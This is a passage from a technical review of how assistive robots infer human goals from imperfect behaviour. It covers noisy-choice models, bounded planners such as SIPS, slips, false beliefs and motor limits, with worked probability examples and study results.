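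Researchers are still developing methods of this kind. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration to speed up the inference. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) applies online estimation to tasks where a person and a robot control the same system, but replaces β with "level-k" reasoning, a game-theory model in which people differ in how many rounds of "what will the other one do?" they think through. The robot compares how the system moved with the prediction for each level, and gradually gives less weight to old comparisons. It then chooses its action using the probabilities of all the levels, not just the most likely one. This describes differences between people better than random noise does, but it models how deeply people reason about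 a partner and doesn't cover mistakes like forgetting about a second door.

### Counting similar paths once

Bobu and colleagues address a different fault, which appears when the options are whole paths. Suppose two equally good paths lead to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. The noisy-choice model gives each a probability of 0.5. If we add two more paths on the right that are almost identical to the existing one, the model gives each of the four a probability of 0.25. The left path's probability is halved even though the person is still choosing between left and right.

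Their remedy, LESS, divides each path's exponential score by its total similarity to all the available paths. Three near-copies on the right then share roughly the weight of one path, and the left path keeps its probability of 0.5.

An online experiment tested this with 80 people, excluding three who failed an attention check. When people could go around an obstacle by one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left one. A separate group of 37 people saw three good paths on the right instead of one, and 41% of them chose the left. For this group, the noisy-choice model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the noisy-choice prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though the task was very simple and LESS wasn't exact either.

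The fault also affects goal inference. The noisy-choice model splits probability among similar paths, so the robot learns too little from a path with many near-copies and too much from an unusual one. A person with a stiff shoulder may take unusual paths all day, and a robot using this model could wrongly infer a strong preference from the shape of those movements.

Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. A robot can't consider every path an arm could take, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives, and the choice of sample can affect its conclusion. In a task about keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the noisy-choice model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but there was no clear difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations,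 the noisy-choice model was more consistent. They had no independent record of what people wanted, so they could measure how consistent the conclusions were but not how accurate.

LESS wouldn't help with the wasted key. Opening the door and fetching another key are too different to count as near-copies, so LESS gives the same figures as before.

### A separate β for each kind of evidence

People are better at some ways of expressing a wish than others. Someone with a tremor may struggle to show a robot arm how to hold a cup but easily choose between two videos of the arm holding it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore argue that a robot should measure β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and presses of a stop button. To measure it, the experimenter first gives the person a known goal, then finds the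 β that best fits how well the person expresses that goal.

In simulated grid worlds, fitting β led to better inferences than using the common default of 1, especially when the simulated people made many errors. Guessing β too high did more harm than guessing it too low, because a robot with a high β treats a person's mistake as strong evidence against their true goal. When the person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of that goal falls exponentially as β rises.

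Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and answered comparison questions. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose what to ask for, because it could request comparisons if it estimated that someone's demonstrations were poor. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low values of β, even when the person was equally noisy at both. At low β, a person might demonstrate almost anything, but a comparison can leave out the uninformative options. Seven people is a small sample, but the result suggests that a robot helping someone with poor motor control should rely more on comparison questions and less on demonstrations.

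Ghosal and colleagues advise setting β low when a good estimate isn't available. They argue mathematically that this does little harm, but they assume that the robot starts with no favourite among the possible rewards. A caretaking robot often does have one. A low β keeps the robot from reading too much into a person's mistakes, but it also makes the robot slow to correct its own wrong assumptions about what the person wants. Suppose a feeding robot starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a woman wants her lunch, and the right response to the spoon is worth 3 points more than the wrong one. At β = 1, pushing the spoon away once lowers the probability that she wants to eat from 0.90 to 0.31. At β = 0.1, it lowers the probability only to 0.87, and she has to push the spoon away eight times before the probability falls below 0.5.

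### Errors that follow a pattern

Much human error is systematic. People often look only a little way ahead, overrate their chances, or believe they control things that depend on luck. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested how such biases affect a robot trying to infer rewards. They used simulated people because they couldn't assign a bias to a real person or be sure what that person wanted. They created each bias by changing one part of the standard calculation of an action's value. For example, a short-sighted person discounts later rewards too heavily, and an optimist inflates the probability of good outcomes.

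Most of the biases could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, provided the robot knew the bias. In one simulation, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences merged between two cars. A driver who planned seven steps ahead did much the same thing under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if he cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Watching him gave the robot about half of the information it could have gained about his preferences.

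Random noise can be informative in the same way. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always takes tea, whether the preference is slight or strong. At β = 1, a noisy chooser takes tea 62% of the time if it is worth half a point more than coffee and 98% of the time if it is worth four points more, so an observer can infer how strong the preference is from how often the person makes the "mistake" of taking coffee.

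These benefits disappear if the robot has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had the robot treat every bias as noise, with β fixed at 10, its inferences became much worse, and in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. The harm from the wrong model was far greater than the differences between biases.

Ghosal and colleagues got a milder result when they fitted β. Fitting it reduced errors for simulated people who were short-sighted, but not for those who were too optimistic, and the fitted model often did much worse than a model of the actual bias. Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so the high setting in the earlier experiments may have caused part of the damage. But even the best β leaves errors that only a more accurate model of the person can remove.

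That account doesn't have to be exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed random noise. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, treating someone who ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps as someone who gradually discounted the future, or the reverse. An engineer who knows that the player with the key looks only a few steps ahead may not need to know exactly how many.

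## Inferring goals from short-sighted plans, slips and confused goals

The player with the key opened the first door because she hadn't thought about the second one. A human model can represent this mistake if it includes her planning and allows that planning to stop too early. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built such a model, called a bounded planner, in which a person plans a few steps ahead, acts, and then plans again.

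### Plan a little, act, plan again

The model produces behaviour in five stages. The first happens once, and the other four repeat at every time step.

1. Goal: the person has one goal, g, from a fixed list, such as holding the blue gem. The robot starts with a prior probability for each goal on the list.
2. Partial plan: she has a plan for her next few actions. She keeps it while it still covers the situation she is in, and otherwise extends it.
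3. Action: she takes the next action in the plan.
4. New state: she moves a square, picks up a key or opens a door.
5. Observation: the robot sees the new state, possibly with some error.

Unlike the noisy-choice model, which puts the randomness in the action, this model puts it in how she makes the plan. The plan then fully determines her action.

Her planning is a search through possible future states, and it has a budget, η, which is the largest number of states she will explore before she stops and acts. The model draws a new budget each time she plans:

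η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q)

We can picture this as a person who keeps her patience with probability q after each state she explores, and stops searching once she has lost it r times. In most of their tests, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set r to 2 and q to 0.95, which gives an average budget of 2 × 0.95/0.05 = 38 states. About one search in ten stops before ten states, and about one in 28 reaches a hundred. So the model treats very short and very long plans as unlikely.

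A second rule decides which states she explores. It adapts A\*, a standard route-finding method that always explores the most promising state next. A\* scores each state by f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g), where c is the cost of getting there and h is a quick guess at the remaining distance to the goal. Lower scores are better. The model makes this choice slightly unreliable:

P(expand s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ)

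γ sets the noise in her search. At γ = 0.1, the value in most of the tests, she is about 22,000 times as likely to explore a state as one that scores one step worse, but at γ = 0.5 she is only about 7 times as likely. The formula has the same form as the noisy-choice formula, but it governs what she considers next rather than what she does. When the budget runs out, her plan is the route to the last state she picked.

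Most of the short-sightedness comes from h. In the gem mazes, h measures the distance to the gem and ignores locked doors. A square just beyond a door can therefore look promising even if reaching it uses up a key she needs later. A long search would reveal this problem, but a short one may end too soon.

The last rule is that she plans again only if her plan has run out or she reaches a state the plan didn't cover. Otherwise she carries on, however bad the plan is. If the man with the magazines planned only as far as the cabinet, he won't think about his full arms until he gets there.

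### The wasted key again

In the wasted-key example, suppose that a search for gem A must explore 30 states to find the route that fetches the other key, and that any shorter search gives a plan that goes straight through the door. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the search stops too early 46% of the time, so the likelihood of opening the door if she wants A is 0.46. Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, it was 4 in a billion billion.

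If she wants gem B, which is just behind the first door, almost any search will find it, so the likelihood of her opening that door is close to 1. Opening the door still favours B, but only by about 2 to 1. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants A falls to about 0.32.

Then she walks past gem B towards the second door. If she wants A, she is following her plan, and the likelihood is again close to 1. If she wants B, walking past it would take a very odd plan, so we can give it a likelihood of 0.01. The odds are now about 46 to 1 in favour of A, a probability of 0.98. The noisy-choice robot that estimated β as it went along still gave gem B a probability of 0.77 after five such steps.

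The bounded planner does better because one short search accounts for the opened door and for every step that follows from it.

### Working backwards from actions to plans

To calculate the probability of each goal exactly, the robot would have to add up the probabilities of every plan the person might have made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues approximate this with Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a particle filter, which keeps a set of weighted guesses ("particles") and revises them as evidence arrives. Each particle specifies a goal, a plan and the states that the plan should have led to so far.

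1. Sample. The algorithm draws goals from the prior, for example 10 or 30 particles for each possible goal.
2. Extend. When a new observation arrives, each particle needs a next action. Most already have one in their plan. The algorithm runs a new search, with a new budget, only for particles whose plan has run out or didn't anticipate the current state.
3. Reweight. It multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if that particle is right. In the gem mazes, a particle that puts the player one square away from where the robot sees her loses weight by a factor of about 3,000 compared with one that has her in the right place.
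4. Resample. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the algorithm draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. Heavy particles get copied and light ones tend to disappear.
5. Revive. Resampling can remove every particle for a goal, and the goal could then never return. The algorithm therefore sometimes proposes a different goal for a particle, favouring goals near the person's current position. At other times it finds roughly where a particle's path parted from the observed one, and makes a new plan from there. An acceptance test keeps these changes consistent with Bayes' rule.

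At any moment, the probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that have it.

The second step saves most of the computation. Older methods work out the best action in every situation for every goal before the person moves. Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, told Gordon that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do."

### One failed gem hunt, step by step

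In one of the test mazes, the player wants the blue gem. She has to collect two keys at the bottom of the maze before she opens the doors in front of the gem, but she fails to do so.

She first picks up a nearby key, which could start a plan for any of the three gems, so her goal remains uncertain. She then walks past the door to the red gem. The particles with red as their goal predicted that she would turn there, so they lose weight and SIPS rules out red. At step 19 she ignores the two keys at the bottom and turns towards the first door in front of the blue gem. A perfect planner wouldn't do this for any gem, but a planner that has a short search and favours nearby squares would do it for blue, so blue becomes the most likely goal. At step 21 she uses her only key on the door. The blue gem is now out of reach, but SIPS still gives it the highest probability.

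The noisy-choice model, with β = 5, gave red the highest probability for much of this hunt because red took the least time to reach. Red still ranked highest after she had used the key. From then on the probabilities stopped changing, because no path led to any gem and her actions therefore gave no evidence about which one she wanted.

A third method, which assumes goals are always achievable, had ruled out the red gem by the time the player opened the door. It then went back to treating all three gems as equally likely. In a second failed hunt, it settled on the only gem the player could still get. A care robot that made this mistake would conclude that people who fail to get something want whatever they can still get.

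### What the accuracy figures cover

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues first compared SIPS with human observers. They showed people ten trajectories, six of them failed or inefficient, and asked at regular intervals which gem the player wanted. Across all ten, the correlation with the average human answer was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for a noisy-choice baseline. This was a pilot study with eight subjects according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

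They then tested accuracy on the gem mazes and three other kinds of puzzle. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger somewhere. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. In Intrusion Detection, someone attacks computer servers. The table shows results three-quarters of the way through each trajectory, for SIPS and two noisy-choice baselines. One baseline estimated the values of actions by sampling states at random. The other was given the test trajectories in advance and sampled the states in them, which no robot could do in practice.

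| Puzzle | Goals | SIPS ranks true goal first | Ordinary baseline | Baseline with advance access | Probability SIPS gives true goal | Same, baseline with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Gem mazes | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Block Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

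The baseline with advance access ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS did in all four puzzles, although SIPS gave the true goal a higher probability in three of them. The ordinary baseline did no better than chance in two puzzles because its calculation of action values hadn't converged in the time allowed.

Gordon reported that the new model was "accurate 75 percent of the time" and 20 to 150 times faster than an existing method. The 75 percent figure matches SIPS's average over the four puzzles at the halfway point, where accuracy ranged from 56% in Taxi to 87% in Intrusion Detection. The speed figure applies only to the ordinary baseline. In the paper's timings, that baseline took about 15 times as long per step as SIPS in Block Words, 38 times as long in Intrusion Detection and 179 times as long in the gem mazes, but in Taxi it was about 16 times faster than SIPS. The baseline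 with advance access was faster than SIPS in every puzzle except the gem mazes. The programs also ran on different computers and in different programming languages, so the exact ratios don't mean much.

More importantly, these tests provide little evidence about how well SIPS handles failure. In most of the puzzles, the person can undo any mistake. The method that assumes every goal is achievable beat SIPS on the inefficient trajectories in all four puzzles, though it needed up to 30 times as much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also left the revival step out of the accuracy tests because it is slow and hard to tune, although SIPS needs it for badly failed plans like the gem hunt. They generated the inefficient trajectories with the same bounded planner that SIPS uses to model people, so SIPS had the right human model from the start.

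A separate test used trajectories from five people, who each attempted 30 problems. Three-quarters of the way through a trajectory, SIPS ranked the true goal first in 79% of the gem mazes (chance is 33%) and 73% of the Block Words problems (chance is 20%), so the model is useful for real people as well as simulated ones. But the supplement describes recording a sequence of actions once the person had reached the goal, so this test may have included few or no failures.

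SIPS also can't reliably infer a goal from actions that reveal little about it, even with a correct model of the person. In one test, the simulated person's guess at the remaining distance was very crude, and her actions were close to random. SIPS ranked the true word first only 37% of the time, even though its model of her guess was exactly right.

### Slips and confused goals

The bounded planner always does what it planned to do and never confuses one goal with another. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of error, so in its model a person can plan badly, fail to act as planned, or confuse one goal with another.

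- A slip is an action that the person didn't intend. At each step, with a small probability, she does something other than the next action in her plan, and every other available action is equally likely.
- A plan mistake is an intended action in a plan that can't work or is needlessly long. It comes from the limited search, as before.
- Goal confusion is the temporary pursuit of something that resembles the real goal. Someone who wants to spell "pear" may stack the blocks as "paer". At each step there is a fixed chance that she becomes confused, and the same chance that a confused person recovers.

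Alanqary and colleagues illustrate the difference between a planning error and a slip with a person who leaves home without her keys. If she takes one step outside and turns back, the step looks like a slip. If she walks to the bus stop before she turns back, she probably forgot the keys when she planned the trip.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose she slips 5% of the time and has four equally likely wrong moves, so each has a probability of 0.0125. Suppose also that she forgets to include the keys in her plan 1% of the time. After one step away from the house, a slip and a bad plan are about equally likely. After two steps, the slip explanation requires two slips in a row, which have a probability of about 0.00016, while a single bad plan still explains both steps. The bad plan is now 64 times as likely as the two slips. A robot could use this to decide whether to mention the keys,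 if it can wait for the second step.

Goal confusion matters because a confused person can produce a tidy, finished result. For example, a woman laying the table might swap the knives and forks. A model that doesn't account for goal confusion would treat the swapped layout as what she wanted, and a robot using that model would copy it at the next place.

### Testing the three kinds of error

Alanqary and colleagues tested the model by comparing its inferences with those of human observers. The first experiment used 16 gem-maze trajectories. Some were perfect, some contained slips, some showed the player turning back for a key, and some ended with the gem out of reach. This experiment left out goal confusion because one gem is hard to confuse with another. The researchers recruited 20 people online and analysed answers from 18. The second experiment used 16 Block Words trajectories, each with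 five possible words, and the researchers analysed answers from 27 of 32 people.

In both experiments, the full model's answers correlated more strongly with the average human answer than those of any other model compared, at 0.87 in the first and 0.86 in the second.

The full model's advantage shows in failures like the wasted key. At step 8 of one trajectory, the player locked herself out of reaching the red gem. At that point, the full model assigned a high probability to red being her goal, in line with the human observers' judgments, while the noisy-choice model shifted towards yellow, the only gem she could still reach without a key.

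Alanqary and colleagues adjusted every model's settings to fit the human answers, so a badly chosen β didn't cause this. The best β for the gem mazes was 0.125, the lowest of the six values they tried. An even lower value might have fitted a little better, but only by weakening every inference.

The misspelt word gave a similar result. People recognised "pear" as soon as the player had stacked "paer", and kept that answer when she corrected the order. The full model did the same. The noisy-choice model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

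The researchers also removed one type of error at a time from the model to see which ones mattered. In the gem mazes, the model without slips did much worse on trajectories with slips, and the models without limited planning did much worse on trajectories with bad plans. In Block Words, the model without goal confusion did poorly on misspellings, and the model without slips did worst overall.

Simpler models sometimes did as well as the full model or slightly better. On the gem-maze trajectories with slips, the noisy-choice model and the version without limited planning both slightly beat the full model. In Block Words, other models were slightly ahead on both slips and plan mistakes. The researchers suggest that the plan mistakes in Block Words were too short to matter, because the player had to undo only one or two actions, which random noise can easily explain. A robot watching someone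 make tea may therefore need little more than the noisy-choice model to handle a spoon put down in the wrong place. The full model becomes worthwhile when a mistake lasts for many steps or can't be undone.

These correlations measure how closely a model matches human observers, who can also be wrong. The observers were better at working out goals than at explaining errors. After the last two trajectories, the researchers asked them whether the player had made a mistake and what it was. They noticed mistakes 81% of the time in the gem mazes and 70% in Block Words, but identified slips correctly only 20% of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people don't need to consciously recognise a mistake to infer the goal.

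But a helper does need some idea of what caused the error. If a woman knocks the sugar off the shelf, the robot should pick it up, but if she plans to reach it from a chair that is too low, the robot should fetch it before she climbs. The experiments compared only inferences about goals, so they provide no evidence that a model that matches people's inferences about goals also identifies the error correctly.

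### When nobody supplies a list of goals

So far the robot has chosen from a short list of goals that someone wrote in advance, but few homes have such a list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extends SIPS to cases where the goal could be one of hundreds.

They used Block Words again, but told observers only that the player was spelling an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the blocks, between 145 and 807 words were possible. Considering them all is slow, so the algorithm generates a few at each step. Once the player has stacked part of a word, a simple statistical model of spelling completes it in likely ways. If she puts "i" on top of "nk", for example, the model might produce "pink", which the algorithm then adds to its particles.

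It then checks whether each suggested word explains her actions. If she next puts "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" is still a good way to complete "ink", but someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the "p" she needs. The word therefore loses most of its weight and usually disappears at the next resampling. The weights also correct for how likely the spelling model is to suggest each word, so a word doesn't gain probability just because the model suggests it often.

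The researchers tested this with 100 people, who each watched 8 of 16 scenarios and typed their guesses as they watched. The researchers measured similarity as the overlap between two sets of guesses, where 1 means identical. The new algorithm scored 0.33 to 0.36 against the human guesses, compared with 0.31 for an exact calculation over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for the spelling model alone. Two groups of people scored 0.44 against each other. The differences between the methods are small, but the algorithm was clearly more accurate than the spelling model in scenarios like the one with "pink".

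It was also much faster than the exact calculation. With 20 particles and the quicker of two search methods, it took 0.44 seconds per action instead of 7.3, and gave the true word an average probability of 0.17 instead of 0.15. (These averages are low because they include the early steps, when many words are still possible.)

The version that best matched people kept only two particles. People may guess in a similar way, but a robot using this version would behave erratically, because the probability assigned to the true word varied greatly between runs. With 50 particles, the variation was less than a quarter as large, and the algorithm still took under a second per action.

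Suggesting only likely goals can delay recognition of an unlikely one. In one scenario the player was spelling "chump". Most people thought of "jump" or "hump" and didn't consider "chump" until the last step, and the two-particle version behaved the same way. The exact calculation gave "chump" a noticeable probability earlier because it had included the word from the start. Similarly, a household robot that suggests only common goals would be slow to recognise an unusual habit, such as keeping the bread in the oven.

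The 2024 model still limits how far the person searches, but it again models error as randomness in her actions, applying the noisy-choice formula to action values from the limited search. The study shows how to cope with many goals. None of its four scenario types focused on slips, confused goals or failures that the player couldn't undo, so it doesn't test whether the algorithm can still find the right goal after a serious mistake.

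### Language models as a source of guesses

A spelling model can complete words but contains no information about kitchens. Since 2025, several groups have instead used large language models to suggest goals, because these models are trained on a great deal of text about what people do with ovens and sponges. Some researchers use the language model for more steps. In *AutoToM* (2025), it suggests what a person might want or believe and also estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule.

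Those estimates can be poor. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a block-stacking example in which the only evidence was that someone had put block O on block R. The language model identified O on R as part of some possible goals, but gave every goal the same likelihood, on the grounds that one action wasn't enough to tell them apart. Even a weak assumption that people act towards their goals would have favoured the goals with O on R.

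In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose recipes and revise the list as a person cooked and spoke. In 967 simulated cooking sessions, their robot asked no questions and ranked the right recipe first 57.5% of the time and in its top three 98% of the time. The figures for a comparison system that used only actions were 50% and 87%. But the simulated cooks made no mistakes, and the researchers left imperfect behaviour to future work. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* also assumes that people act rationally and never change their goal partway through.

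The recent system most similar to SIPS is for people who steer a robot arm with a joystick. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats each possible goal as a particle and uses a language model to generate new goals as the scene changes. For example, once the user has opened the oven, the language model might add putting food in it as a possible goal.

The system decides how many goals to keep by looking at how often the language model repeats itself. It requests many suggestions at once, groups those that mean the same thing, and estimates how much of the range it has covered:

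coverage = 1 − (goals suggested exactly once ÷ all suggestions)

If 2 out of 40 suggestions come up only once, the coverage is 0.95, and the system stops there. It discards those two goals, which keeps the list short but may also remove an unusual habit.

Each remaining goal starts with a weight equal to its share of the suggestions. The system then compares the user's joystick movement with the movement the robot would make for each goal, and uses a version of the noisy-choice formula to turn the match into a likelihood. Two safeguards limit the damage from a wrong inference. No goal can have a probability above 0.95, so the system can always switch to another goal. If the user's movement points away from the robot's movement for every goal on the list, the robot stops helping and leaves the user in full control.

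Twelve people from a university campus tried the system, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives, including steering the arm without help. They finished about as many tasks in about the same time as they did without help, but spent less of that time using the joystick.

This system can consider far more goals than the 2020 planner, but its model of error is simpler. Suppose a user steers a gripper holding a plate straight at a closed cabinet. If the robot's method for putting the plate away starts with setting it down and opening the door, her movement doesn't match that method, so the system lowers the probability that she wants to put the plate in the cabinet. If her movement matches no other goal either, the robot leaves her in control. This is safer than helping with the wrong task, but she gets no help opening the door.

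## False beliefs, bodily limits and weakness of will

Someone who steers a plate straight at a closed cabinet may have planned well but wrongly believed that the door was open or that the gripper would nudge it aside. Or she may know what to do but be physically unable to move the joystick as needed. A model that attributes errors to short planning searches and slips would explain these failures badly, because she didn't slip and thinking further ahead wouldn't help her. It would also be a poor explanation of why people resolve to do one thing and then do another when the moment comes.

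### The noodle shop was closed

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled a person who can be wrong about the facts. She assigns a probability to each possible state of the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule when she sees something new. She then chooses by the noisy-choice formula, using values that depend on what she believes rather than on what is true.

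In one example, a figure on a street map takes the long way to a vegetarian café, passing a noodle shop that is closed. Whether her route suggests she wanted noodles depends on what she knew about the shop, so an observer has to infer what she wanted and what she knew together. The table shows this inference with invented numbers, starting from even odds on each question.

| Her favourite | She thinks the noodle shop is | Prior | Likelihood of the long route | Posterior |
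|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | open | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Noodles | closed | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Café | open | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Café | closed | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probability that she prefers noodles has risen from 0.5 to 0.89, although she ate at the café. An observer who assumed she knew the shop was closed would use only the second and fourth rows. Their likelihoods are equal, so he would learn nothing about her preference and would have to attribute the detour to noise or enjoyment of walking.

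Evidence about her beliefs also changes what the observer can infer about her wishes from her walk. If the observer saw her near the shop that morning, and therefore gives only a 0.1 chance that she thought it was open, the probability that she prefers noodles is 0.71.

Evans and colleagues compared their model with human judgement. They asked 40 people to explain this walk in their own words, and 31 others to explain a walk that headed for the café but ended at a donut shop. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds of explanation, plus a small remainder. For both walks, the three kinds people gave most often were the three the model rated highest, with false beliefs and plain preferences ahead of temptation. This agreement is fairly loose, because there were only four kinds to rank. No one could check the answers either, because a figure on a map has no real preferences, and the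 researchers call for a better standard than human opinion.

A home robot needs some record of what the person has had a chance to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates both where objects are and where the person thinks they are. The robot lists the objects whose positions differ between the two estimates by more than a set distance. A language model then picks out those that matter for the current activity, and the robot tells the person about them.

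Knowing what someone believes doesn't reveal what they want, though. In an example from *MindPower* (2025), David leaves a mug on the kitchen table and goes out, and Mia puts it in the dishwasher. When David comes back and looks around, the robot concludes that he is searching for the mug and fetches it. He probably believes the mug is still on the table, but he might be looking for his glasses.

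In *MindHelper*, the robot avoids some unwanted help by not mentioning a person's false belief until the belief blocks what they are doing. The robot could also ask David. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) points out that the classic false-belief test treats the child as an uninvolved observer, whereas a robot in someone's kitchen can interact with the person.

The robot can also have a false belief. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) discusses cases in which the user and the robot disagree about the state of the world. If Mia took the mug back out while the robot was charging, David is right and the robot's correction will send him to the wrong place.

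### Three taps on the bed control

A person can know where everything is and still be wrong about how something works. Suppose a man wants to raise the head of his adjustable bed by 15 degrees. He thinks each tap of the button raises it by 5 degrees, so he quickly taps three times. Each tap actually raises it by 15 degrees, so it rises by 45. A robot that assumes he understands the button will conclude that he wanted to sit up that far.

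Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model people like him as choosing well for the device they think they are using. They start from the usual calculation of an action's value, which in its simplest form is:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)

R is the reward for this step, V is the value of continuing from the next state s′, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Here s′ is the state the person expects the command to lead to, whereas normally it is the state the command actually leads to. The noisy-choice formula then gives the probability that he issues each command.

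To learn what he expects, the robot needs to watch him do tasks whose goals it already knows, such as raising the bed to several marks. It records each situation and the command he gave. It can't learn his expectations from what the bed did next, because he was expecting something else. In outline, it tries different accounts of how he thinks the bed works, calculates how likely his commands would be under each, and keeps the account that makes them most likely.

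A robot needs to see a person do more than one known task to work out how he thinks a device's controls behave. If he only ever raised his bed to a single mark, the robot could explain everything he did by supposing he thinks every button moves the bed straight to that mark. Seeing him pursue several different known goals rules this out. It can also help if the robot favours explanations in which his beliefs are close to how the bed really works.

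Once the robot knows what he expects his commands to do, it can translate them. For each one, it works out the result he expects, then sends the device the command that comes closest to producing it. A tap on the bed control now raises the head of the bed by 5 degrees. The robot can do this without knowing how high he wants to be.

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with translation and 45 without, in varying order. Without translation, they played as though gravity were weaker than it was. Their commands best fit a game in which everything happened more slowly. With translation, they landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less often.

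They also felt more in control, even though the computer was changing their commands. Their average rating for whether the game carried out their intended actions was 2.75 out of 7 without translation and 5.25 with it. The difference wasn't significant when the question left out the word "intended".

The study is weaker evidence about what the players believed, because a slower game would also suit someone who understood the physics but couldn't press the keys in time. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know how a device works but plan with a simplified model of it because that takes less thought. Translation could help in all of these cases, whereas explaining the controls would mainly help people with a false belief.

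A robot that is wrong about what a person believes can learn the wrong preferences. In a simulated maze, Reddy and colleagues scrambled a user's direction buttons without telling the user. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, learned the wrong rewards. The same method learned accurate rewards when the researchers first estimated the user's beliefs about the buttons from tasks with known goals. Estimating beliefs and rewards together, without such tasks, did better than chance but much worse than estimating beliefs first.

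The method also assumes that the person's understanding of the device stays the same, which suits someone who has practised but still finds it awkward. The man with the bed, however, will probably work out the button within a week. If the robot kept shrinking his taps after that, it would be correcting a mistake he no longer makes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. They prove that some methods of inferring that person's preferences have guarantees under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

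### What this person could have done

People also fail because they physically can't do what they intend. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. She wants the cup upright, but even her best attempt tilts it. To work out whether she meant to tilt it, the robot has to decide what to compare her movement with.

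A person's choice set is the set of movements she could have made. The noisy-choice model compares her actual movement with every movement in that set, so the likelihood of her actual movement depends on which movements the robot includes in the set.

Suppose an average user can carry the cup at a tilt of 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, but one particular user can manage only 60 or 80. She demonstrates 60 to the robot, which considers two possible wishes. If she wants the cup upright, every 20 degrees of tilt subtracts a point. If she wants to pour the coffee out, every 20 degrees adds a point. Let β be 1.

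The first robot compares her movement with the average user's choices and favours pouring by about 7 to 1, because most of the alternatives tilt the cup less. The second compares it with her own choices and favours keeping the cup upright by 2.7 to 1, because her only alternative was worse. After three such demonstrations, the first robot's odds for pouring, which she does not want, rise to about 400 to 1, and the second's odds for keeping the cup upright rise to 20 to 1.

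The robot usually has to guess the choice set, meaning the movements available to the person. Jonnavittula and Losey show that a robot that overestimates what the person can do may become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will, at worst, learn nothing and keep its prior. They therefore advise erring towards underestimation. Their proofs assume that the person always picks the best movement available.

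Waiting for her to reveal her limits takes too long, because people who are trying to do well rarely make their worst movements. With two possible movements and β at 5, the chance of seeing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead start with the movements she has shown and generate similar or simpler alternatives, for example by adding small errors or removing some of her joystick commands.

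They tested this with ten students, who guided a robot arm under limits the researchers imposed. In the coffee task, moving the arm sideways also tipped the cup. The method estimated what the students wanted more accurately than one that assumed they could demonstrate anything, and the students preferred it. The study does not show that the generated alternatives match what someone with a tremor can do. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that users differ in reaction time, precision and strength, so each person may need their own model.

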